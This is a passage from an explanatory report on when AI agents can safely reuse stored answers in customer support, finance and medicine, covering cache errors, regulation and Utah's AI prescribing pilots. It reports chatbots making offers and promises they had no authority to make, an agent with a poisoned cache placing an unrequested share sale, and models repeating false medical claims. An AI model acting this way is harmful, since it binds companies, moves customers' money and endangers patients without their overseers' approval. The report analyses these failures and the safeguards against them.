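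Another Cursor customer told Goldman that support had sent her the same canned response several times without fixing her problem, and that she stopped using the product. When a customer asks the same thing again, the first answer has probably failed, even if it matched the question well. The system should not reply to the repeated question with any stored answer.

A car dealer's chatbot made a different mistake in 2026, when it presented a customer's loan balance as a purchase offer. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the customer asked BMW Toronto about selling back his 2021 BMW X3. The chatbot, Quinn, offered him C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his loan, and booked an appointment to complete the sale. An employee noticed and withdrew the offer, but the dealer reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC got in touch, reportedly at an extra cost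 of about C$7,000. Reading a live record would not have prevented this unless a program also checked that the figure came from the field for purchase offers.

The evidence for some other stories is weaker. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a university law journal article, discusses a chatbot that gave a customer 80% off an order worth more than £8,000, but its source for the story is an anonymous Reddit post. The article argues that courts should apply existing agency law to such promises, so that a business is bound by what its chatbot tells customers. ICTRecht's *Responsible use of AI chatbot for customer service* says that Dutch regulators have heard of support bots that gave the wrong opening hours or return policy.

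Courts don't always hold a company to what its AI system says. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a Chinese AI service about a university, and the answer described a campus that doesn't exist. When he objected, the service promised to compensate him if it was wrong. He sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, Sixth Tone reports, because an AI system can't make a binding promise by itself and the developer had not authorised it to make one. The law firm Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026 and explains that Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault. A company that uses a support agent is in Air Canada's position, because that airline's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, whereas Liang was using a general service to look up facts about a university unrelated to the developer.

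### What a support agent may reuse

General help, such as how to reset a password, commits the company to nothing, so an agent can reuse it until the product changes.

An agent needs to check terms that depend on a date or a plan each time it answers, and the newest version of a policy is not always the right one. Suppose the subscription company cuts its pause limit from three months to one on 1 March but lets annual subscribers keep their old terms until they renew. An annual subscriber who signed up in January can still pause for three months. An agent that always reads the latest policy would get this wrong, so the lookup has to use the version that governs the customer's contract. The filters that AWS suggests, such as product, region and user segment, therefore need to include the purchase date.

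An agent should never reuse a stored answer to act on an account or make an offer. A price, discount or promise to waive a fee applies to one customer, and if the agent repeats it to another, the company may have to honour it.

A stored answer may not be enough when a customer asks to speak to a person. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A stored message about opening hours would not meet that requirement. The Dutch privacy and competition regulators, AP and ACM, already expect companies to offer a real employee and to keep chatbots from giving misleading or incorrect information, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots can’t replace human customer service staff* (2025).

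### A bank's false hits

*Reducing False Positives in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Semantic Caching*, a case study published by InfoQ, describes a semantic cache that was built to answer common banking questions but gave customers confident, wrong answers. A customer who wrote "I don't want this card anymore" received instructions for closing an investment account, a match with a similarity score of 0.887. Another who was looking for a cash machine received instructions for checking a loan balance.

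The team took 100 questions and approved answers from banks' websites and wrote ten variations of each, including slang, typing errors and very short versions such as "cancel zelle?" (Zelle is an American payment service). They ran these 1,000 queries through caches with seven different embedding models, in four stages:

1. The cache started empty and used a similarity threshold of 0.7. After each miss, it stored the new question with the model's answer.
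2. The team adjusted the threshold for each embedding model.
3. They loaded the cache in advance with the 100 original questions and 300 distractors, which were similar questions that needed different answers.
4. They stopped vague, misspelt and very short queries from entering the cache.

The table shows results for instructor-large, the model with the fewest errors at the end, and for a smaller model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The article reports errors as a share of all queries, and the table also gives errors per hit.

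| Stage | instructor-large: hit rate | Errors per request | Errors per hit | all-MiniLM-L6-v2: hit rate | Errors per request | Errors per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty cache, threshold 0.7 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 60.8% | 19.3% | 31.7% |
| 2. Adjusted threshold | 63.7% | 14.1% | 22.1% | 60.8% | 19.3% | 31.7% |
| 3. Preloaded cache | 79.5% | 5.8% | 7.3% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| 4. Filter on new entries | 77.6% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 70.2% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

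InfoQ's article presents this as a fall in error from 99% to 3.8% and concludes that cache design matters more than the threshold. But 99% is a poor baseline, because at a threshold of 0.7 the cache using instructor-large accepted a match for all but one of the 1,000 queries. Raising the threshold to 0.93 removed 85 of the 95 percentage points of error the team eliminated.

The conclusion is better supported once the threshold is sensible. This is clearest with the small model because its threshold stayed at 0.7 throughout. Preloading the cache halved its errors, and the filter halved them again. With an empty cache, the first question on any subject has no correct match, so the cache can return a wrong one. Preloading supplies the correct match from the start. The filter helps because an entry such as "cancel?" resembles a request to cancel almost anything. With instructor-large, the filter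 lowered the rate of wrong hits by two points without reducing correct ones.

Conditions in a real bank would be harder. Every test query was a variation of one of the 100 questions, so the preloaded cache always held the right answer. Real customers also ask questions outside that list, and any cache hit on those is a false hit. The test also checked only whether the cache chose the right entry, not whether the answer was out of date.

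If each cache hit saves two cents and 4.9% of hits return a wrong answer, reuse is justified only when a wrong answer costs less than about 41 cents, assuming that fresh answers are never wrong. InfoQ's article suggests an error rate below 2% of queries for the most critical financial guidance. At the same hit rate, a 2% error rate would raise the limit to 78 cents, which is still much too low to justify reusing any reply that could lead a customer to miss a loan payment.

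The remaining errors could also cause problems for an agent. The cache mixed up credit cards and debit cards, and it matched "How do I buy stocks after hours?" with general instructions for buying shares. It also matched "Can I skip my loan payment this month" with an answer about what happens when a borrower misses a payment. A reader might notice that this answer doesn't grant permission, but an agent managing the customer's payments might treat it as background information and cancel the transfer. The article recommends adding a second model to compare the candidates and a final layer of rules, similar to the checks in PayPal's system.

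### Live figures and the rules behind explanations

Prices, balances, limits and eligibility should always come from the system of record. An agent might store a customer's balance of $2,000 in the morning and rely on it to pay a $900 bill in the afternoon, after $1,500 in rent has left the account at noon. If the bank charges $35 for the overdraft, that mistake costs as much as about 22,000 lookups at 0.16 cents each. A stored transfer limit goes out of date just as easily, because each transfer uses up part of it. Eligibility for a loan can change with a missed payment or a new address.

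An explanation can stay in the cache longer, but only until the rule it describes changes. In the test set, the approved answer on Zelle is that a customer can cancel a payment only if the recipient hasn't enrolled in the service. That answer applies to every customer and should expire when Zelle or the bank changes the rule. An agent still has to look up whether the particular recipient is currently enrolled before it tries to cancel a payment.

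Wrong explanations can last for years. In *DRN-5671811*, a complaint decided by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, a customer said Barclays staff had read him an inaccurate script when he opened a product in January 2025. He said the script had been wrong for ten years, and Barclays accepted that it was inaccurate. No AI was involved, but a script is also a stored answer. The customer received no compensation because he had spotted the mistake at once. The ombudsman had no power to investigate what other customers had been told.

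### Duties that bear on reused answers

Financial firms have to follow the same rules whether a person, a model or a cache produces an answer. FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains in *GenAI* that its rules are technologically neutral and that generative AI can raise issues of supervision, communications, record-keeping and fair dealing. Its Rule 3110, for instance, requires each firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business.

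The table lists some of the main binding rules. Most predate generative AI. A firm should check each rule's current text for amendments and exceptions.

| Duty | Binding rule | What it requires, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | FINRA Rule 2210 | Brokers must not make false or misleading statements to the public |
| Accuracy | Principle 7 of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Firms must communicate in a way that is clear, fair and not misleading |
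| Suitability | SEC Regulation Best Interest (2019) | A broker's recommendation must be in the particular retail customer's best interest |
| Suitability | EU investment services law, MiFID II (2014) | The firm must assess suitability, and automating the advice doesn't reduce its responsibility |
| Records | SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers must keep business communications for at least three years |
| Payments | Regulation E of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Banks must investigate errors that customers report in electronic transfers, usually within ten business days |
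| Payments | EU payment services directive (2015) | A customer's authentication of an online payment generally covers one amount and one payee |
| Pre-trade controls | SEC Rule 15c3-5 (2010) | Brokers must block orders that exceed credit limits, break price or size limits, or look like duplicates |
| Pre-trade controls | MiFID II | Firms that trade by algorithm must set limits and prevent erroneous orders |

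An agent can't reuse a personal recommendation, because financial advice has to suit the individual customer. A 30-year-old and a 64-year-old might both ask, "Should I move my pension into shares?", and advice that suits one may harm the other. The agent can reuse an explanation of how shares differ from bonds, but even that text can become advice depending on the question. For example, "people close to retirement often hold more bonds" reads like a recommendation when the person asking is 64. According to DutchNews.nl (2025), the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, has warned that banks' chatbots could cross the line between general information and advice. A firm therefore has to look at the question and the reply together to classify the reply as information or advice.

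Record-keeping affects how a firm builds its cache. If the log holds only a cache entry's identifier and the entry expires after a day, the firm can't show two years later what it told the client. The firm has to log the full text of every reply, including cached replies, along with the source version and the time. The same log helps a bank investigate payments that customers dispute.

Under the EU's rule on authentication, a customer who approves a $50 payment to one supplier hasn't approved $50 for another, so an agent must not store an approval and reuse it for another payment. American law gives less guidance on agents, and it may be unclear how Regulation E treats a mistaken payment by an agent the customer chose to use.

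Pre-trade controls cap losses from a bad order, but they don't check that the order matches what the client asked for. If an agent reuses a plan that still contains another client's order for $8,000 of shares when this client asked for $5,000, the order will pass a $10,000 limit. A suitable limit might have stopped the simulated financial agent with a poisoned cache from selling 5,000 shares, but a patient attacker could plant smaller orders. The amount and the security should come from the client's own instruction, and a program should compare the finished order with it. The program can also attach a limit price based on a live quote, so that the order doesn't go through on worse terms if the price moves.

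### Guidance on agents

Regulators have so far dealt with AI agents mainly through guidance. FINRA's December 2025 annual report (FINRA, 2025) was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes "trade execution agents" that analyse the market, devise strategies and carry out transactions with varying amounts of human oversight. It asks firms to share their experience to help FINRA shape future guidance.

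FINRA had not changed its formal rules when InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* appeared in January 2026. The article says that in the meantime firms should expect strong supervision, clear limits on an agent's scope and authority, and good logging and auditing. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* summarises further guidance, an AI risk management framework for financial services issued by a partnership that includes the US Treasury.

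The Dutch regulators are writing guidelines on chatbots in customer service, and ACM invited comments until 17 May 2026. bz.nl's *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots* points out that companies are already fully responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. It also describes an EU legal duty, due to apply from August 2026, to tell customers at first contact that they are dealing with a chatbot.

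A firm that ignores guidance doesn't necessarily break the law, but following the advice on limits and logs would help it meet the binding rules. If an agent kept no record of which stored answer it used, the firm would find it hard to prove that it supervised the agent at all.

### Limits on reuse in each field

Both tables assume that the agent acts without human review, and even answers reused freely need a good match and an expiry date.

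**Customer support**

| Reuse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Freely | How to reset a password; how two products differ |
| After a check | Return periods, pause limits and fare conditions, matched to the customer's country, plan and purchase date; the steps for a common request |
| Never | Order status, amounts owed, offers and discounts, approvals, results of past actions, requests for a person |

**Finance**

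| Reuse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Freely | What a bond is; how compound interest works |
| After a check | How to cancel a type of payment, if the rule still stands; the steps for calculating a financial ratio |
| Never | Prices, balances, limits, eligibility, personal recommendations, payment approvals, trade orders |

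## Medicine

A medical question often leaves out facts about the patient that determine the answer. Someone who asks only "How much apixaban should I take?" hasn't given their age, weight, kidney function, allergies or other medicines, or said whether they are pregnant. Two patients can type this same question, giving a similarity score of 1.0, and need different doses.

### One question, several correct doses

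Apixaban, sold as Eliquis, prevents and treats blood clots, and its main danger is bleeding. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, the usual dose on the US label is 5 mg twice a day. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice a day if at least two of these are true:

- the patient is 80 or older;
- the patient weighs 60 kg or less;
- the patient's blood contains at least 1.5 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly.

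Under the label, doses of 5 mg or 10 mg are also halved for patients who take certain other drugs, such as the antifungal ketoconazole. A patient with a new clot in the leg starts on 10 mg twice a day for a week, regardless of age or weight.

| Patient | Reason for treatment | Age | Weight | Creatinine | Dose, twice a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Atrial fibrillation | 68 | 82 kg | 1.0 | 5 mg |
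| B | Atrial fibrillation | 84 | 55 kg | 1.0 | 2.5 mg |
| C | Atrial fibrillation | 84 | 70 kg | 1.2 | 5 mg |
| D | Atrial fibrillation, also takes ketoconazole | 68 | 82 kg | 1.0 | 2.5 mg |
| E | New clot in the leg, third day | 84 | 55 kg | 1.0 | 10 mg |

Suppose a pharmacist approves the answer "5 mg twice a day" for patient A and the system stores it. The answer is also right for C. But if the system reused it for the others, B and D would take double the label's dose and could bleed, while E would take half the dose needed and E's clot could grow. Giving every older patient the lower dose instead would leave C with less protection against a stroke.

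The answer can also go out of date without any change to the label. A patient with atrial fibrillation who is 79 and weighs 58 kg should take 5 mg, but her dose halves on her 80th birthday. Checking the label's version wouldn't detect this, because only the patient's age has changed.

### What must match before reuse

For apixaban, a program would have to compare at least these fields:

| Field | Why it matters |
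|---|---|
| Medicine, form and strength | Two tablets of the wrong strength can double the dose |
| Reason for treatment and its stage | B and E differ only in this |
| Age, weight and kidney function | They determine the lower dose in atrial fibrillation |
| Other medicines and supplements | Some raise the level of apixaban, and others, such as aspirin, add to the bleeding risk |
| Liver disease, artificial heart valves, recent bleeding and planned surgery | The patient may need to stop the drug or use another one |
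| Pregnancy and breastfeeding | The balance of risks changes |
| Allergies and past reactions | A serious reaction rules the drug out |
| Country and label version | The European label has an additional kidney rule |

Each value needs a date, since a creatinine result from last year may no longer be accurate. A missing value has to count as a mismatch, because a program that treats an unknown weight as normal could give patient B the dose meant for patient A.

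Two patients will rarely match on this many fields, so storing finished answers saves little. It makes more sense to store the dosing rule, which is the same for every patient under that label, and have an ordinary program apply it to current values from the patient's chart. The refund plan similarly combines stored steps with amounts from live records.

### When the retrieved text is wrong

An agent that retrieves health information depends on the quality of the text it retrieves. Wang and colleagues point out in their review of retrieval research that even PubMed, a widely used database of medical papers, contains fraudulent studies.

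In a study for *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested how 20 language models handled false medical claims. They inserted a made-up recommendation into hospital discharge notes, collected health myths from Reddit, and used 300 short cases written by doctors. The models accepted about a third of the false claims when the researchers presented them neutrally. They accepted nearly half of those in discharge notes but only about 9% of those from Reddit.

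The Reddit posts contained common myths that a model may have seen corrected many times, whereas the false instructions in the notes were new and sounded plausible. The low figure for Reddit therefore doesn't show that models are good at judging forum answers. An agent that rewrites a forum answer in the style of a clinical note might also make it more dangerous.

In an earlier experiment, Omar and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) put one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test, into each of 300 cases. Six models repeated the detail or built on it in 50–82% of their answers. Warning them in the prompt about inaccurate information reduced the average from 66% to 44%, which is still far too high for an agent that prescribes.

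Models can also miss that a claim has been withdrawn. Thelwall and colleagues (2025) gave a small version of ChatGPT 217 academic papers that journals had retracted or critics had seriously questioned, and asked it to assess each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the concerns. Not all of the papers were medical, and newer models may do better, particularly if they can search for retractions. A program can catch retractions more reliably by checking each paper's status before the model sees it.

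### Health advice in AI search

The Guardian reported in January 2026 that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had given misleading health advice. One told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, advice that suits much of the population but is dangerous for these patients. Specialists said many of them need the opposite, because they struggle to maintain their weight and may become too weak for treatment.

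Another summary listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for differences such as age and sex. A patient with liver disease could have wrongly concluded from it that a result was normal.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the summaries linked to reputable sources and advised people to seek expert help. It later removed the summaries for some of the liver searches. The company also said its clinicians had found much of the information accurate and supported by good websites. Even if so, a range that a good website states correctly can still be wrong for a particular reader, and a link to a doctor's advice doesn't help once an agent has acted on the summary.

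### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

The clearest American examples of AI prescribing without prior review by a doctor come from Utah. A state office can exempt a company from certain state rules while it tests an AI product. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

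A renewal reuses a stored answer. A doctor chose the medicine and dose at some point, and the system decides whether that decision still holds for the same patient. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or pill bottle.
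2. The system compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a network that shares prescription histories. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.
3. The system asks why the patient takes the medicine, whether it works, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to the pharmacy. Otherwise it sends the case to a doctor.

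The system can't start a medicine or change a dose. A patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to a doctor. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, but after the pilot's first phase, that physician doesn't have to see it before it goes out.

Apixaban was on the original list of medicines. The agreement's list of checks omits the patient's weight. It includes whether the patient has completed the appropriate tests, but doesn't explicitly require the system to read the results. A patient who has turned 80 since her last prescription could pass the identity and dose checks and have it renewed at the old strength.

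The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) explains that a dispensing record may lack recent kidney results, a new pregnancy, an allergy, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The office still recommended that patients be encouraged, but not required, to share their full medical record or have a free video visit. It argued that doctors often renew prescriptions without reviewing recent results, and that pharmacists in Utah can already give a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's approval.

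The memorandum also argued that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with its citing kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. For apixaban, it proposed sensible conditions: screening for bleeding before each refill, a first supply of only 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90, and current laboratory values on file before any release. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that Doctronic's list no longer includes the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, but its summary of contract changes doesn't include the apixaban conditions.

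In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal in the first phase. This review addressed the board's concern only during that phase.

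Refusing renewals also has risks. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths each year are linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. A patient who runs out of apixaban, for example, loses its protection against stroke. When an agent can't confirm that an old prescription is still appropriate, it should get the patient to a doctor or pharmacist quickly, not just reject the request.

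### New prescriptions for acne

In September 2026, Nolla Health launched a second kind of pilot, in which its AI system can issue a first prescription. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults in Utah can use it for acne that isn't severe. The system examines facial images and the patient's answers, then selects from treatment plans that people approved in advance, and it can't write its own.

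In effect, the system chooses from a curated store of answers, all of them creams and gels, including tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The state forbids the system to prescribe pills. Before the model chooses a treatment, fixed rules exclude anyone under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding patients, people with severe acne, and people with organ impairment or another known reason not to use the drugs. This removes many of the patients for whom a standard answer would be wrong. However, the rules depend on what patients report, and a patient may not know she is pregnant.

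Acne is also a good place to start because most mistakes do little harm. An unsuitable cream may irritate the skin for a few days, and the patient can stop using it. According to its FAQ, the state is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer does more harm or is harder to undo.

### Earning permission to act

Both pilots begin with a doctor approving each prescription and later loosen that requirement. The table shows the original plan for renewals and the reported plan for acne.

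| Stage | Renewals | Acne |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients |
| A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

Accounts of the acne pilot differ in their details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a second stage that covers 500 patients, with daily reviews. According to the state's FAQ, two physicians check each prescription in the first stage, with weekly reviews in the second and a monthly audit of at least 10% in the third. Before a system can advance, it must also have at least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed exclusions "across hundreds of cases", according to the FAQ.

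Staged review works well for finding common faults. If the system misread one prescription label in ten, doctors would almost certainly notice within the first 100 patients, before any mistakes reached a pharmacy. The second stage tests the system under the conditions it will work in, but errors reach patients before doctors see them. This is tolerable for a skin cream but much less so for an anticoagulant.

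These samples are too small to reveal rare faults. By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious error are consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. The limit is 1.2% after 250, 0.6% after 500 and 0.3% after 1,000. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that the system fails to recognise, there is a 55% chance that none of the first 600 patients would have it, in which case the doctors could not see the failure.

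A pass mark for agreement is also easier to reach by luck in a small sample. A system that agrees with doctors 93% of the time has a 29% chance of scoring 95% or more on a test of 100 cases, but only about a 4% chance on a test of 500. The agreement rate gives a disagreement over two similar creams the same weight as a missed pregnancy, so the separate requirement of no missed exclusions matters more.

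Combining many medicines weakens the evidence further. Doctronic's list had about 190, so the first 250 patients would have supplied fewer than two cases per medicine on average. The state later required 250 prescriptions within each medication group before that group could advance. This is an improvement, but a group can still include medicines with very different risks. For example, a group containing both aspirin and apixaban could reach 250 mostly through aspirin prescriptions.

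A doctor's agreement doesn't prove that a prescription is right. If the system never collects a patient's weight, a doctor who reads only its notes won't have it either, and both may approve the wrong dose. To catch such errors, reviewers would need to contact some patients, check their full records and find out what happened to them afterwards.

Early results are inconclusive. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that no one had reported a serious safety incident to it. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

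Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites later figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. Of 2,317 refill requests from January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The low completion rate may reflect caution, and the state wants companies to treat a referral to a doctor as the system working correctly. But it also leaves fewer completed renewals from which to judge safety. If the 3% disagreement rate applied to 600 renewals, a doctor would have decided differently in about 18 of them.

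Reviewing a sample of prescriptions later will find rare errors slowly. If a system made two serious mistakes in a month and doctors reviewed a random 10% of its prescriptions, they would have a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of seeing at least one. For acne, the state requires companies to report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which every prescription goes back to a doctor for approval. That rule helps only when someone connects the harm to the prescription.

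### Software whose advice a clinician can't review

A state can suspend its own rules but not federal law. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
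3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in guidance that it revised in January 2026. The revision is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the professional must still be able to review the reasons. Software that advises patients directly doesn't meet the third condition. An agent that prescribes before a clinician has reviewed its decision doesn't meet the fourth, so it can't use this exemption.

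Losing the exemption doesn't automatically make the software illegal, but the FDA may have to authorise it as a device. The agency may also decide not to enforce that requirement. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewal pilot. The agency could reverse that enforcement decision. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, says the acne pilot raises the questions of whether the system is a device and whether it needed FDA review before launch.

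The fourth condition also affects how a hospital designs a store. If a doctor sees only "5 mg twice a day", she can't tell whether the answer suits her patient. She needs the dosing rule, its source and date, the patient values the program used, and a note of any missing values.

The EU has no general exemption from its Medical Device Regulation for software just because a clinician can review its advice. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, which normally requires an assessment by an independent body. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A program that calculates a dose for a particular patient is generally a medical device, but one that only stores documents or finds them with a simple search generally isn't.

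The EU's AI Act also requires that users of AI medical devices needing an independent assessment can interpret the output, and that people can oversee and override the system. A cached dose with no explanation would make those duties hard to meet. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, so developers need to check the current text and dates. The EU's rules on cross-border care define a prescription as one issued by a health professional legally entitled to do so, so an agent probably could not prescribe in its own name.

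### Approved answers and the wrong patient

Singh and colleagues argue that replacing a fresh answer with a vetted one "strictly elevates safety and reliability" in medical assistants, but they tested their cache on general chat and search queries, not medical ones. Their argument is still persuasive for general information. A pharmacist can check one explanation of how apixaban works, and everyone who asks will get the same accurate text, whereas a model that writes a new explanation each time could make a mistake in any of them.

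The argument for reusing approved answers fails for doses unless the system also checks the patient. Suppose fresh answers misstate the usual dose 2% of the time, the approved answer never does, and one patient in ten needs a lower dose. The approved answer would still be wrong for 10% of patients. Singh and colleagues' cache includes a model that judges whether an answer depends on the person asking, and that model could block the reuse of this answer. But its only inputs are the new question, the stored question and the stored answer, so it can't detect that the patient weighs 55 kg.

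A fresh answer isn't safe either if the model lacks the same facts. Its advantage is that it can ask for the patient's age and weight or read the chart, while a cache that replies immediately does neither. The best arrangement uses approved text for the rule and current records for the patient, with a clinician deciding whenever the two don't clearly fit. For an agent acting without human review, the limits are then:

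| Reuse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Freely | What a medicine is for; what a blood test measures |
| After a check | A dosing rule from the current label, applied to the patient's chart; a choice from an approved list of low-risk treatments, once a program has ruled out excluded patients; a patient's own prescription for a low-risk medicine, if nothing relevant has changed |
| Never | A dose worked out for someone else; an interpretation of another patient's results; old values for weight, kidney function, allergies or current medicines; a doctor's approval of an earlier prescription |
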